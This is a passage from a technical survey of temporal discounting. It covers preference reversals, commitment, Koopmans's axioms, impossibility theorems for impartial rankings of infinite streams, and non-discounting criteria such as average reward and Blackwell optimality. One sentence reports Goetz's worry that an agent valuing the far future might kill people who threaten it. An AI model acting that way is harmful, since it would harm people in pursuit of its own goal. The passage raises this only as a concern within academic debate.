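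If an agent restarts these mixed weights at every step, it will reverse its plans. It prefers 130 in four steps (worth 46.7) to 100 in three (worth 42.7). Three steps later, it compares 100 now with 130 in one step, worth 130 × 0.70 = 91, and takes the 100.

Mixed weights also arise when an agent discounts only for the chance of stopping and doesn't know its own hazard. Suppose it is either fragile, with a 0.5 chance of surviving each step, or sturdy, with a 0.9 chance, and it thinks the two equally likely. Its probability of surviving t steps is then exactly the mixed weight above. Peter Sozou (1998) interpreted hyperbolic discounting in this way, as uncertainty about a constant hazard. If the hazard could be any positive number, and the agent's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 per day, the average probability of surviving t days is

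∫ e^(−ht) · 5e^(−5h) dh = 5/(5+t) = 1/(1+0.2t),

where h is the hazard. These are the weights of the person who gave up waiting for the 110.

This agent need not give up, because its survival is evidence that it is sturdy. After it survives three steps, the probability that it is sturdy is 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or about 0.85, and its chance of surviving the next step has risen from 0.70 to 0.84. So 130 one step away is worth about 109, and the agent waits for it as planned. In general, survival to time k divides every remaining weight by the probability of surviving that long. This rescales the weights by a common factor, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem the agent is consistent. The agent with the exponential beliefs also keeps to its plan. After 30 days it expects a hazard of only 0.2/7, about 0.03 per day, and values 110 tomorrow at 106.9.

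The agent would reverse its plans only if it forgot what it had learned from surviving and returned to its original beliefs each day. But a new and unfamiliar risk would justify the original weights again. For example, someone who has waited a month for one debtor to pay has learned nothing about the next debtor from the wait, only about the first.

### Naive, committed and self-predicting planners

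An agent whose weights will change can deal with its future selves in several ways. A naive planner chooses the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow that plan. A committed planner removes its later options so that it has to follow the plan. A self-predicting planner predicts what it will do later and chooses the best current action given that prediction. Strotz called this last strategy consistent planning.

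Lattimore and Hutter give a small example in which all three behave differently. An agent can take a reward of 4 immediately and get nothing afterward, or take 1 and go on to a second step, where it chooses between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. At the first step, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it weights rewards at the two remaining steps by 3 and 1.

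| Planner | Rewards received | Value by the first step's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1, 3, 0 | 5 |
| Self-predicting | 4, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Committed | 1, 1, 3 | 9 |

The naive planner goes on because it expects to receive 1, 1 and 3. At the second step, however, it values an immediate 3 at 9 and 1 followed by 3 at only 6, so it takes the immediate 3. The self-predicting planner predicts this and takes the 4. It would give up as much as one unit of value for a way to bind itself to the original plan, because it values that plan at 9 and the 4 at 8.

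Strotz thought that people often pay to commit themselves. He cited Christmas clubs, savings schemes whose poor returns are otherwise hard to justify, and he had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He believed that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities keeps commitment from being more common, since people will also pay to keep their options open.

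Foresight doesn't always change behaviour. The person with 110 units to spend over three days uses 60 on the first day, whether naive or self-predicting. With logarithmic utility, the later self will split the remainder in the ratio 2 to 1, however much is left. Robert Pollak proved in 1968 that naive and self-predicting people always save the same amount under logarithmic utility. If the value of an extra unit falls faster as spending rises than it does under logarithmic utility, a self-predicting person saves more than a naive one, to make up for later misspending. If it falls more slowly, the self-predicting person saves less than the naive one, because the later self will waste part of the savings.

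Strotz's solution for a planner who predicts their later choices was simpler. He argued that in continuous time the planner acts as though discounting at a constant rate, equal to their true rate at the present instant. For weights of 1/(1+0.2t), that constant rate is 20 per cent a day, although the planner's true rate at a delay of a month is below 3 per cent. The derivation holds all later consumption fixed while the planner chooses consumption at the present instant, so it leaves out the main thing a saver controls, which is how much is left for later selves.

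Later authors have treated the problem as a game in which every time step is a separate player. Each player chooses one action and values the whole future by its own weights. A solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, a policy that no player would want to depart from at its own step, whatever has happened before. Lattimore and Hutter proved that such a policy always exists if the far future contributes little enough to value. With such a policy, the agent that postponed for ever can cash in. It does best to cash in now if it expects to wait at the next step, and to wait if it expects to cash in then, so the equilibrium policies alternate. In one, the agent is ready to cash in at every odd step and gets 1/2 at the first step. In the other, it is ready at every even step and gets 2/3 at the second.

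Having two equilibria is itself a problem, because the first and second selves both prefer the 2/3, but neither can improve on the 1/2 by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter consider this a further reason to choose time-consistent weights. The problem can be worse in models of saving. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, summarise results for quasi-hyperbolic weights, which apply one extra discount to everything after the present and are otherwise geometric. Self-predicting agents with these weights save less than the geometric benchmark, and in a standard growth model the game between their selves has a continuum of equilibria.

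Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, study a different kind of change, in which each self discounts geometrically but γ varies from one self to the next. In their example, an agent can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With γ = 0.95 it prefers the 110, whose value at step 3 is 104.5. One step later its γ has dropped to 0.75, which lowers that value to 82.5, so it switches to the 100. They also mean their model to cover people who grow more patient with age. These people are inconsistent too, because the weights 0.75ᵗ and 0.95ᵗ are not rescalings of each other. An agent with dated weights, however, can grow more patient with age and stay consistent, because its younger self already applied the later weights to the later dates.

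With a constant γ, a computer can find an optimal policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Gan and colleagues show that no such method exists for the game between selves. Even when every self up to some date T has the same γ and every later self cares only about its immediate reward, any general method for deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action needs exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty arises when T is large, because T then takes few digits to write down but many steps to work back from. When γ approaches a fixed value over time, Gan and colleagues can usually find a date after which all selves choose the same policy, then solve for the earlier selves by working backward one self at a time.

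### What people do

Psychologists have found choices like those in the hyperbolic example since at least the 1980s. Gan and colleagues cite a 1994 laboratory study by Leonard Green, Nathanael Fristoe and Joel Myerson, in which people preferred $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but $20 now to $50 in three weeks. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 2002 review by Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue for wider criticisms of discounted utility.

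*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest test, a survey in 61 countries that kept 13,629 of 25,877 responses after checks for attention, speed and completeness. Each participant first chose between receiving about a tenth of the average monthly household income immediately and receiving 10 per cent more in a year. In the United States, the choice was $500 now or $550 in twelve months. The later amount rose to $600 and then $750 for people who kept choosing the earlier money, and fell to $510 and then $505 for those who kept choosing to wait. Other questions replaced gains with payments, multiplied the amounts by ten, or moved both dates a year into the future.

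The survey tested for five departures from the standard model, and 54 per cent of participants showed at least one. On a scale from 0 (always patient) to 19 (always impatient), the average score was 10.3, and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries explained at most a fifth of the variation. Ruggeri and colleagues found that a participant's income relative to the national median did not predict the discounting score, whereas Strotz had supposed that imprudent planning was concentrated among people with low incomes.

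Some of the five departures are stronger evidence against geometric discounting than others. The most common, at 40.1 per cent, was to discount gains more than losses. Another, at 13.8 per cent, was to wait for $5,500 rather than take $5,000 sooner, but to take $500 rather than wait for $550. A geometric discounter could show either pattern if its utility for money had the right curvature, because the amounts differ between the questions.

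Present bias is harder to explain away. A person with present bias takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one. Both choices involve the same two amounts, so the shape of the utility function can't explain the switch, and no single γ fits both answers. A fifth pattern, shown by 10.7 per cent of participants, can't come from any set of weights that depend on delay, because these participants discounted more over two separate years combined than over the same two years in a single choice.

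All the amounts in the survey were hypothetical, and the participants were younger and better educated than the populations they came from. Anyone who always took the earlier money showed no present bias, however uneven their weights were, so a low rate of present bias can reflect strong impatience. Where inflation was high, for example, people discounted gains more heavily and showed less present bias. Choices about money also depend on prices and on whether the payer can be trusted, so they are an imperfect guide to patience.

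The participants also made all their choices in one sitting, which matters more for Strotz's question. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* explains why, using three conditions from the economist Yoram Halevy (2015). Stationarity, which Koopmans had made an axiom, means here that today's ranking of two dated rewards depends on the time between them and not on how far off they are. Consistency means that the ranking of the same two rewards doesn't change as their dates approach. Invariance means that a person gives the same answer to "now or tomorrow?" whenever they are asked. Any two of these imply the third.

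| Agent | Stationarity | Invariance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant γ | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic weights that depend on delay | no | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic weights fixed to dates, or an unknown hazard with updating | no | no | yes |
| Geometric weights with a γ that changes with age | yes | no | no |

Questions asked in a single sitting can test only stationarity. Present bias in the survey is therefore equally consistent with someone who will break their plans and someone who doubts that the money will come but will be reassured as time passes. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to ask the same people again later. The few experiments that have done so found that a substantial number of people violate invariance, and that many of those who changed their minds had satisfied stationarity. These people belong in the last row of the table, but the usual explanation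 of reversals puts everyone in the second.

### Whether reversals make an agent exploitable

The usual argument that rationality requires constant discounting is that a trader could cheat an agent who discounts in any other way. Suppose the person with weights 1/(1+0.2t) owns a claim to 100 on day 30. On day 0 a trader offers to exchange it for a claim to 110 on day 31, for a fee of 0.5. The exchange raises the claim's value to the person by about 1, so the person accepts. On day 30 the trader offers to buy the new claim for 100 in cash, less a fee of 5. The person now values the claim at 91.7, which is less than 95, and accepts again. The person ends up with the original 100 on day 30, less two fees, and the trader has taken no risk.

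Keeping the original claim would have been better by the weights of both day 0 and day 30, since the fees bought nothing. This counts against the objection that the earlier and later selves want different things and each got what it wanted, even though Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". The agent that postponed for ever did even worse, with no trader involved.

The argument works against a naive planner, but the trader must know the person's weights and can exploit each claim only once. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out that someone with the same preferences on day 0 who sticks to the plan cannot be exploited. A self-predicting planner also escapes, because it foresees that it will sell on day 30 and so refuses the first exchange and keeps its 100. It may still pay for a binding contract to wait, an expense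 a consistent agent would avoid, but it then gets the 110.

The argument also proves less than its supporters wanted, because it doesn't show that γ must be constant. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, an agent whose weights are fixed to dates never reverses its preferences, so the trader can't collect both fees from it, whatever the shape of its weights. A constant γ requires the further assumption that the weights depend only on delay, and the threat of exploitation gives no reason to accept that. The threat also doesn't favour one γ over another, since an agent with γ = 0.01 is as safe from this trader as one with γ = 0.99.

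If an agent reverses its preference, an observer who wants to know its goal has to decide which preference to go by. Strotz doubted that this question had a clean answer, but in practice he would trust a person to divide resources among future dates as long as none of them was close. He would also let people bind themselves to such a division if it began a couple of years later. He worried about decisions that bring immediate satisfaction but leave the person worse off later. In the example, this favours the plan to wait for the 110, which the person held until five days before the smaller payment.

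## 1960 to 1980: deriving impatience from axioms

Strotz assumed that an agent discounts and asked which discount function would let it keep to its plans. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, instead started from a few simple conditions on how an agent ranks endless programmes of consumption. Without assuming discounting, he proved that any agent who meets these conditions is impatient, at least for broad classes of programmes. As HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* points out, he borrowed the method from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who also started from preferences and derived a formula from them.

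### The five postulates

A programme lists one outcome for every period, without end. U is a function that gives the higher number to whichever of two programmes the agent prefers. Koopmans imposed five postulates on it:

- Continuity: a small change in a programme changes its utility only slightly. Two programmes are close if they never differ by much in any single period. A reward of 1.001 for ever is close to Steady, but a programme that matches Steady for a million steps and then pays nothing is not.
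- Sensitivity: in at least one case, a change in the first period alone changes the utility. An agent that ranks futures by their long-run average breaks this postulate.
- Independence of the first period from the rest: the ranking of two first-period outcomes does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of two continuations does not depend on what came first.
- Stationarity: if two programmes start with the same outcome, the agent ranks them as it would rank what remains after deleting that outcome and moving everything else up one period.
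- Best and worst programmes: some programme is at least as good as every other, and some programme is no better than any other.

Ordinary tastes can violate the third postulate. Someone who dislikes having the same dinner twice in a row wants vegetables tonight if tomorrow's dinner is fish, and fish tonight if tomorrow's is vegetables. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* uses the same taste as a counterexample to stationarity. A person may prefer the menu (fish, vegetables, fish) to (vegetables, fish, vegetables), but reverse that ranking when a fish dinner comes before both. The second fish dinner may be just as enjoyable as the first, since the person dislikes the repetition itself.

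A modeller could record last night's dinner in the state, as with the trip to Rome, but Koopmans's programmes contain only outcomes. According to Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, Koopmans regarded independence as a way to make the investigation easier. He did not defend it as realistic.

### Why impatience follows

The postulates give a recursion in which utility now is a function of today's outcome and the utility of what follows:

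U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V( u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …) ).

Under independence, the agent's ranking of today's outcomes doesn't depend on what follows, so a single number u(x₁) can represent today. Independence and stationarity together mean the agent ranks continuations the same way whether they start today or tomorrow, so the number U(x₂, x₃, …) can represent everything after today. The function V combines these two numbers into the utility of the whole sequence, and it increases with both. The Bellman equation for a fixed course of events is the special case V(u, U) = u + γU.

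Deriving impatience requires one more argument. It is easiest to follow if outcomes are amounts and more is always better. The argument also uses monotonicity, the condition that a programme at least as good as another in every period is at least as good overall. Koopmans included this condition in a 1972 version of his theorem.

Consider a life of bad days, b, with a single good day, g. Suppose that the agent doesn't mind waiting, so that g tomorrow is at least as good as g today. By stationarity we can put another b in front of both programmes, so g in two days is at least as good as g tomorrow, and so on. The utility of the programme therefore never falls as the good day recedes. It can't exceed the utility of having g every day, so it approaches some limit L, which is above the utility of having b every day. At the limit, one more b in front makes no difference:

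V(u(b), L) = L.

By continuity, there is also an amount c, more than b and at most g, such that getting c every day has utility exactly L. Putting one more c in front of that programme leaves it unchanged, so

V(u(c), L) = L.

But V rises with today's outcome, and c is greater than b, so the two equations can't both be true. The agent must therefore prefer to have the good day today. The argument depends on the future being endless, because if there were a last day, the good day could not be postponed forever.

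### From the recursion to a discounted sum

The recursion still allows an agent's patience to depend on how well off it is. Suppose V(u, U) = u + β(u)U, where β is 0.9 after a reward of 0, 0.8 after a reward of 1 and 0.65 after a reward of 2. If only zeros follow, the agent prefers 2 then 0 (total value 2) to 1 then 1 (1.8). If it will instead get 2 in every later period, the continuation has a value of 5.71, and the agent prefers 1 then 1 (5.46) to 2 then 0 (5.34).

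A discounted sum requires a further postulate that excludes such agents. The ranking of outcomes in the first two periods must not depend on anything later. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call this initial-tradeoff independence and give a complete proof. By stationarity, the same independence holds for periods two and three, three and four, and so on, which together make every group of periods independent of the rest. By a theorem of William Gorman, utility can then be written as a sum, v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + …, with a separate function for each period. Delaying everything by one period must not change the ranking, so each function is the same multiple γ of the one before it.

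The proof also shows why γ must be below 1. Let R be the value of getting c in every period, so that R = u(c) + γR. If γ = 1, u(c) must be 0 for every c, and the agent would be indifferent between all outcomes. If γ > 1, R = u(c)/(1−γ) falls as u(c) rises, so an agent that prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days would prefer bread if it had to eat the same food every day forever.

Bleichrodt and colleagues show that an agent who ranks every conceivable programme according to Koopmans's postulates must have bounded utility in each period, a consequence Koopmans did not foresee. If utility were unbounded, some programme would have utilities of at least 1, 1/γ, 1/γ² and so on. Each period would add at least 1 to the discounted sum, and a continuous ranking cannot accommodate the infinite total. They therefore exclude programmes in which the remote future can always overturn a preference.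 If consumption grows by a factor a every period and utility is consumption to the power s, the agent can rank such programmes only if γaˢ is less than 1. With 3 per cent growth and square-root utility, γ must be below about 0.985.

### Swapping periods

An impartial agent, one that doesn't care which period a reward falls in, seems a natural alternative to Koopmans's. Suppose it can choose between two programmes:

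A = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
B = 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

Suppose stream A gives utility 1 in odd periods and 0 in even periods, and stream B is the same except that it gives 1 in period two. An agent that prefers any stream that is better in some period and worse in none must prefer B. But B is also a rearrangement of A. The first 1 stays in place, the 1 in period three moves to period two, each later 1 moves two periods earlier, and every 0 moves two periods later. An agent that is indifferent to all rearrangements must be indifferent between A and B, so no agent can have both properties.

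The problem may lie in the rearrangement, which can move every 1 except the first to an earlier period because there are infinitely many 1s. Rearranging finitely many periods can't turn A into B, because B has one more 1 than A over any stretch long enough to include all the changes. In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) considered the weaker requirement that the agent be indifferent to swapping any two periods. He proved, crediting Menahem Yaari, that no complete and continuous ranking of infinite streams satisfies even this requirement and also respects improvements in every period.

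Continuity is the most technical of these conditions and the easiest to give up. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2003) dropped it and required only that a number represent the value of each programme. They proved that the conditions still cannot all be met, even if every reward is 0 or 1.

To prove this, let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let X(r) be the programme that has a 1 in period n if qₙ is less than r, and a 0 otherwise. Let Y(r) be the same programme with one 0 changed to a 1. Y(r) is better than X(r), so there is a gap between their utilities. If s is larger than r, infinitely many fractions lie between them, so X(s) has infinitely many 1s that X(r) lacks. At most one swap moves the extra 1 of Y(r) into one of those periods, so X(s) is better than Y(r), and the gap for s lies above the gap for r. The gaps for different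 real numbers therefore don't overlap, so each contains a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such utility function exists.

Diamond's theorem follows, because a complete and continuous ranking that respects improvements always has a numerical representation. The proof does not apply to a discounting agent, because the swap used in the proof changes the value of the agent's programme.

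Stationarity conflicts with a slightly stronger form of impartiality even without assuming continuity or a numerical utility function. Lauwers considers an agent that is also indifferent to swapping the two periods in every successive pair at once. This agent is indifferent between 1,0,1,0,… and both 0,1,0,1,… (every pair swapped) and 0,1,1,0,1,0,… (only the first pair swapped). The two swapped streams both start with 0, so by stationarity the agent is still indifferent after deleting that 0 from each, which leaves 1,0,1,0,… and 1,1,0,1,0,1,…. Since the agent is also indifferent between 1,0,1,0,… and 0,1,0,1,…, it must be indifferent between 1,1,0,1,0,1,… and 0,1,0,1,0,1,…, although the former is better in period one and equal in every other.

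### Rankings that nobody can write down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that an impartial ranking exists if the agent needs neither continuity nor a number for each programme. Greinecker and Nielsen give a short version of his construction in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* Two programmes count as equal if finitely many swaps turn one into the other. One programme ranks above another if, after some such swaps, it is at least as good in every period and better in at least one. This leaves many pairs unranked, but a theorem from set theory guarantees that some complete ranking agrees with all these comparisons.

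Steady and Invest are one of the unranked pairs, because no finite number of swaps removes the ten 0s from Invest or puts a 2 into Steady. Svensson's theorem permits a complete ranking that places Steady above Invest and another that does the reverse, so an agent can't use the theorem to choose between them.

No one can describe such a ranking explicitly, either. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured this in 2003, and Zame (2007) and Lauwers (2010) confirmed it. Zame showed that the ranking would give rise to a non-measurable set, which has no well-defined size. He also showed that the ranking's existence can't be proved without a strong form of the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist but gives no way to construct them. Lauwers proved a similar result for rewards of 0 and 1, even if the agent has to respond only to improvements in infinitely many periods.

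Zame also claimed that almost all pairs of programmes would be tied. Greinecker and Nielsen refuted that claim with an impartial ranking that has almost no ties, but they confirmed his other theorems.

Any ranking that someone can write down must therefore do at least one of three things: favour some periods over others, ignore some improvements, or leave some pairs of programmes unranked. A discounting agent favours earlier periods, and an agent that judges only long-run performance ignores some improvements.

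### Whether an agent ought to discount

Koopmans said he preferred, on ethical grounds, to treat generations alike, but he set this preference aside because it conflicted with his postulates. The philosophers Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls held that the timing of a good or a harm does not matter in itself, although a distant good may count for less because it is less certain. Ramsey objected to discounting on the same grounds.

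Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used arithmetic to argue against discounting in *Against Discount Rates* (2008). At γ = 0.95 per year, sparing one person from torture today outweighs sparing 168 people a century from now. Saving the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600 would have justified burning more than 1.2 billion people in 2008. Yudkowsky accepted discounting for interest, lost opportunities and the risk of catastrophe, but objected to treating a harm as less bad merely because it comes later, which he compared to racial discrimination.

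Interest rates are a poor guide to how patient people are, and they are not evidence that anyone ought to be impatient, although some readers replied that people do accept 5 per cent interest.

Kenneth Arrow (1999) defended discounting on the ground that, without it, morality would demand too much of the present generation. If one generation can make an investment that gives a small benefit to every later generation forever, the undiscounted gain is infinite, and the first generation should sacrifice almost everything to make it. In his Nobel lecture, Koopmans called it "perhaps a pity, but not a sin" to deny distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption when providing it would require too much sacrifice in the present.

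Both arguments assume that later generations will be at least as well off as earlier ones. Lauwers gives an example in which they are not. A community can harvest a forest sustainably, for a utility of 0.25 per period for ever. Or it can hold back for n periods at 0.1, cut at full capacity for n periods at 1, and have nothing after that. If we multiply discounted sums by 1−γ, so that a constant utility is worth itself, the second plan is worth

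(1 − γⁿ)(0.1 + γⁿ),

which reaches 0.3025 when γⁿ = 0.45. A discounting community that can choose n will therefore destroy the forest. A higher γ only postpones the cutting, which starts after about 80 periods at γ = 0.99 and about 800 at γ = 0.999.

Goetz, in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, argued that if we accept the standard assumptions, we should accept such conclusions too. He imagined a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy at the speed of light, with utility proportional to the number of stars it has reached, which grows roughly as the square of time. He halved the discount weight every ten years, in line with returns on investment, so γ is about 0.933 per year. Half the total value then falls within the first 39 years, 99 per cent within 121, and about 2 parts in 10²⁷ after year 1,000. Goetz wrote that only 3.3 per cent of the value comes after the first ten years.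 That figure is the share within the first ten years, but his conclusion about the far future still holds.

Goetz thought that feeling concern for the distant future was weak evidence against exponential discounting, because he believed that every other kind of discounting was inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem undercuts this argument, since an agent can attach any weights to fixed dates and still keep to its plans. Goetz's discount rate is also open to the objection about interest. He did recognise a danger in caring about the far future, which is that an agent that did so might kill most people alive today if they threatened that future.

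One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed a bounded utility that does not discount rewards. Suppose, for example, that U = 1 − 2^(−N/100), where N is the total of all non-negative rewards the agent ever receives. A total of 100 is then worth 1/2 whenever it arrives, and no gamble can be worth more than 1. But every programme with an infinite total is worth 1, so the agent is indifferent between Steady, Invest and a hundred per step for ever. By Basu and Mitra's theorem, any numerical utility that is unchanged by swaps, bounded or not, must also be unchanged by some improvement. Yudkowsky objected instead that a designer whose own utility is unbounded should not build a machine with a bounded one, because the machine could throw away an unlimited amount of value.

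The theorems give limited support for discounting because their conditions conflict only when the future is endless. Over any fixed number of periods, an undiscounted sum ranks all programmes, is continuous, stays the same when two periods' rewards are swapped, and rises when any reward rises. If the process will certainly end within 10,000 years, the theorems give no reason to value a reward in year 100 less than one today. A constant chance of ending in each period, however small, also removes the conflict, because it keeps the expected total finite.

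Uncertainty about the hazard can bring the problem back. With the beliefs that gave a survival probability of 5/(5+t), the process is certain to end, but its expected length is infinite.

The theorems also don't favour any particular γ. Each preference that satisfies the postulates has exactly one discount factor, but that factor can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* tries to derive stationarity from neutrality by treating distance from the present and calendar date as separate things. Even if this succeeds, it supports only a constant discount rate, which could be zero.

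The choice matters a great deal over long periods. Lauwers reproduces figures by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber for the smallest return that justifies investing a dollar today:

| Years until the return | γ = 0.9862 (1.4% a year) | γ = 0.9737 (2.7% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2.00 | $3.79 |
| 100 | $4.02 | $14.36 |
| 200 | $16.13 | $206.11 |
| 1,000 | $1.1 million | $372 billion |

John Ferejohn and Talbot Page concluded in 1978 that the search for a fair discount rate was futile. They suggested looking instead for principles of fairness between generations and using them to constrain a discounted sum. In the forest example, a rule that every generation must get at least 0.2 would save the forest at any γ.

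## 1960 to 2026: agents that do not discount

The impossibility theorems imply that an agent that treats all periods alike must ignore some improvements or leave some pairs of futures unranked. Each criterion below that never discounts does one or the other.

### Average reward

Ronald Howard's 1960 book avoided infinite totals by dividing them by time. The average reward of a policy, also called its gain, is

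g = lim (1/T) E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1) ] as T grows without limit.

Dewanto and Gallagher explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) that Howard chose the gain, which is the long-run average reward per step, because the total reward can diverge. In a finite MDP, the gain is always finite for a stationary policy, which is one whose choice depends only on the current state.

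Steady has a gain of 1 and Invest a gain of 2, so an agent that maximises average reward chooses Invest. For Sam, who parties or relaxes every weekend, the gain depends on how often each policy leaves him healthy. If he always relaxes, the share h of healthy weekends satisfies h = 0.95h + 0.5(1−h), which gives h = 10/11 and a gain of 7 × 10/11, or about 6.36. If he parties when healthy and relaxes when sick, he is healthy on only 5/8 of weekends, and the gain is 6.25.

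Rewards over any finite stretch of time do not affect the gain. Suppose an agent spends a thousand steps at zero reward before it starts Invest. Over T steps, the delay lowers the average reward by at most 2,000/T, which goes to zero as T grows, so this policy also has a gain of 2. An agent that cares only about its gain would also be indifferent to an extra reward of a million at the first step.

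The gain can also jump when a policy barely changes. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent presses a button that stops it for good. If the agent never presses the button, the gain is 1. If it presses the button with a probability of one in a million at each step, the gain is 0. For a discounting agent with γ = 0.99, the same change lowers the value only from 100 to 99.99. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that such jumps can make it inefficient to improve a policy by small adjustments.

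### Bias

An agent can choose between policies with equal gain by adding up how far each reward lies above or below the gain. This total is the policy's bias. Steady has a bias of 0. Invest's rewards are 2 below its gain for ten steps, so its bias is −20, and the version that first wastes a thousand steps has a bias of −2,020. An agent that maximises gain first and then bias prefers Invest to the version that wastes steps.

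The running surplus over the gain does not always converge. For example, the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … have a gain of 1 and a running surplus of 1, 0, 1, 0, …. In such cases, the bias is the long-run average of the running surplus, which here is 1/2.

Gain and bias are also the two leading terms of the discounted value when γ is near 1:

V = g/(1−γ) + bias + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

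For Invest at γ = 0.99, this gives 200 − 20 + 0.9 = 180.9, the value in the earlier table. As γ rises, the gain term outgrows the other terms, so a sufficiently patient discounter compares gains first, then biases if the gains are equal, and then remainders if the biases are equal too. Arthur Veinott (1969) split the remainder into further terms and used them to define a series of increasingly strict criteria.

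### Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell (1962) looked for a policy that is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1, and proved that every finite MDP has one. The proof, as Grand-Clément and Petrik outline it, compares the values of any two stationary policies that always pick the same single action in a given state:

1. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation gives one linear equation per state. Solving them expresses the value of each state as one polynomial in γ divided by another.
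2. The difference between two policies' values in a state is therefore also a ratio of polynomials. It is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many, so two policies can change places only finitely often.
3. A finite MDP has finitely many such policies and states, so there is a last γ below 1 at which any two policies change places. Take any larger γ and a policy that is optimal for it. No other policy can overtake it as γ rises further, so it stays optimal all the way to 1.

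The value of Invest minus the value of Steady is (2γ¹⁰ − 1)/(1−γ), which is zero only when γ is about 0.933. Invest is better for every larger γ, so it is Blackwell-optimal. Sam's Blackwell-optimal policy is to relax every weekend, which becomes best at γ = 30/31, about 0.968. This threshold is high because the two best policies have similar gains, 6.36 and 6.25.

A Blackwell-optimal agent is still slightly impatient. It prefers a single reward of 1 now to the same reward one step later, because 1 is more than γ for every γ below 1. An agent that compares options only by gain and bias is indifferent, because both are the same for the two options.

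The theorem can fail if there are infinitely many states. One example is the earlier agent that can collect a reward only once, where the reward is n/(n+1) at step n. A geometric discounter waits longer to collect it the closer γ is to 1, so no single policy is best for every γ near 1. An agent that doesn't discount can always do better by waiting another step. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) extends Blackwell's result to some agents that are not risk-neutral.

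### Overtaking

An agent can also compare running totals directly. One future overtakes another if its total eventually stays higher by at least some fixed margin. Invest overtakes Steady after twenty steps. Overtaking also ranks 1.9 per step forever above 1 per step forever, which Ramsey's method cannot do because both plans have infinite shortfalls.

Jonsson (2020) gives an example in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* where the overtaking criterion selects neither of two reward streams. "Direct" gives rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0, …, and "Detour" gives a reward of c followed by the same rewards one step late (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …). Direct's lead in cumulative reward alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sign, so neither stream overtakes the other.

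Veinott's remedy averages the lead over time, a criterion Jonsson calls average overtaking. Here the average lead is 1 − c, so Direct is better exactly when c is below 1. In finite MDPs, this criterion selects the same policies as maximising the gain first and then the bias.

| Criterion | Choice between Direct and Detour |
|---|---|
| Average reward | indifferent, whatever c is |
| Overtaking | Direct if c ≤ 0, Detour if c ≥ 2, no ranking in between |
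| Average overtaking | Direct if c < 1, Detour if c > 1, indifferent at c = 1 |
| Blackwell optimality | Direct if c ≤ 1, Detour if c > 1 |
| Discounting with γ | Direct if c < 2/(1+γ), Detour if c is larger |

Some economists use a weaker definition, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy overtakes it. Both choices are then optimal for every c between 0 and 2, so the agent cannot use this definition to choose between them.

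### Jonsson's axioms for a zero discount rate

Jonsson asked whether an agent that doesn't discount has any reasonable alternative to average overtaking. He started with five axioms about streams of expected rewards:

- Improvement: a stream that is better in some period and worse in none is better.
- Equal treatment: swapping the rewards of two periods makes no difference.
- Agreement with finite horizons: if one stream is better whenever both are cut off after n periods, for every large enough n, it is at least as good overall.
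- Stationarity: putting the same first reward in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking, as in Koopmans's postulate.
- Translation: adding the same stream of rewards to both streams doesn't change their ranking.

He proved that if a stationary policy is at least as good as every other stationary policy under such a ranking, it is also optimal among stationary policies under average overtaking. The converse fails because simple overtaking satisfies all five axioms, yet there may be no optimal stationary policy under it. Two more axioms require the agent to rank all streams that a stationary policy can generate in a finite MDP, and to satisfy a continuity condition. With these added, the ranking must agree with average overtaking on all such streams.

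A shorter list of assumptions has the same consequence. It keeps improvement and translation and adds a compensation principle, under which delaying a stream by one period makes no difference if the agent receives the stream's average reward during the added period. Direct averages a reward of 1 per step, so Detour is exactly as good as Direct when c = 1.

Take two streams u and v with equal averages, and let σ be the sequence of u's running leads over v. The difference between u and v in each period is the change in the lead, so

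u − v = σ − (0, σ),

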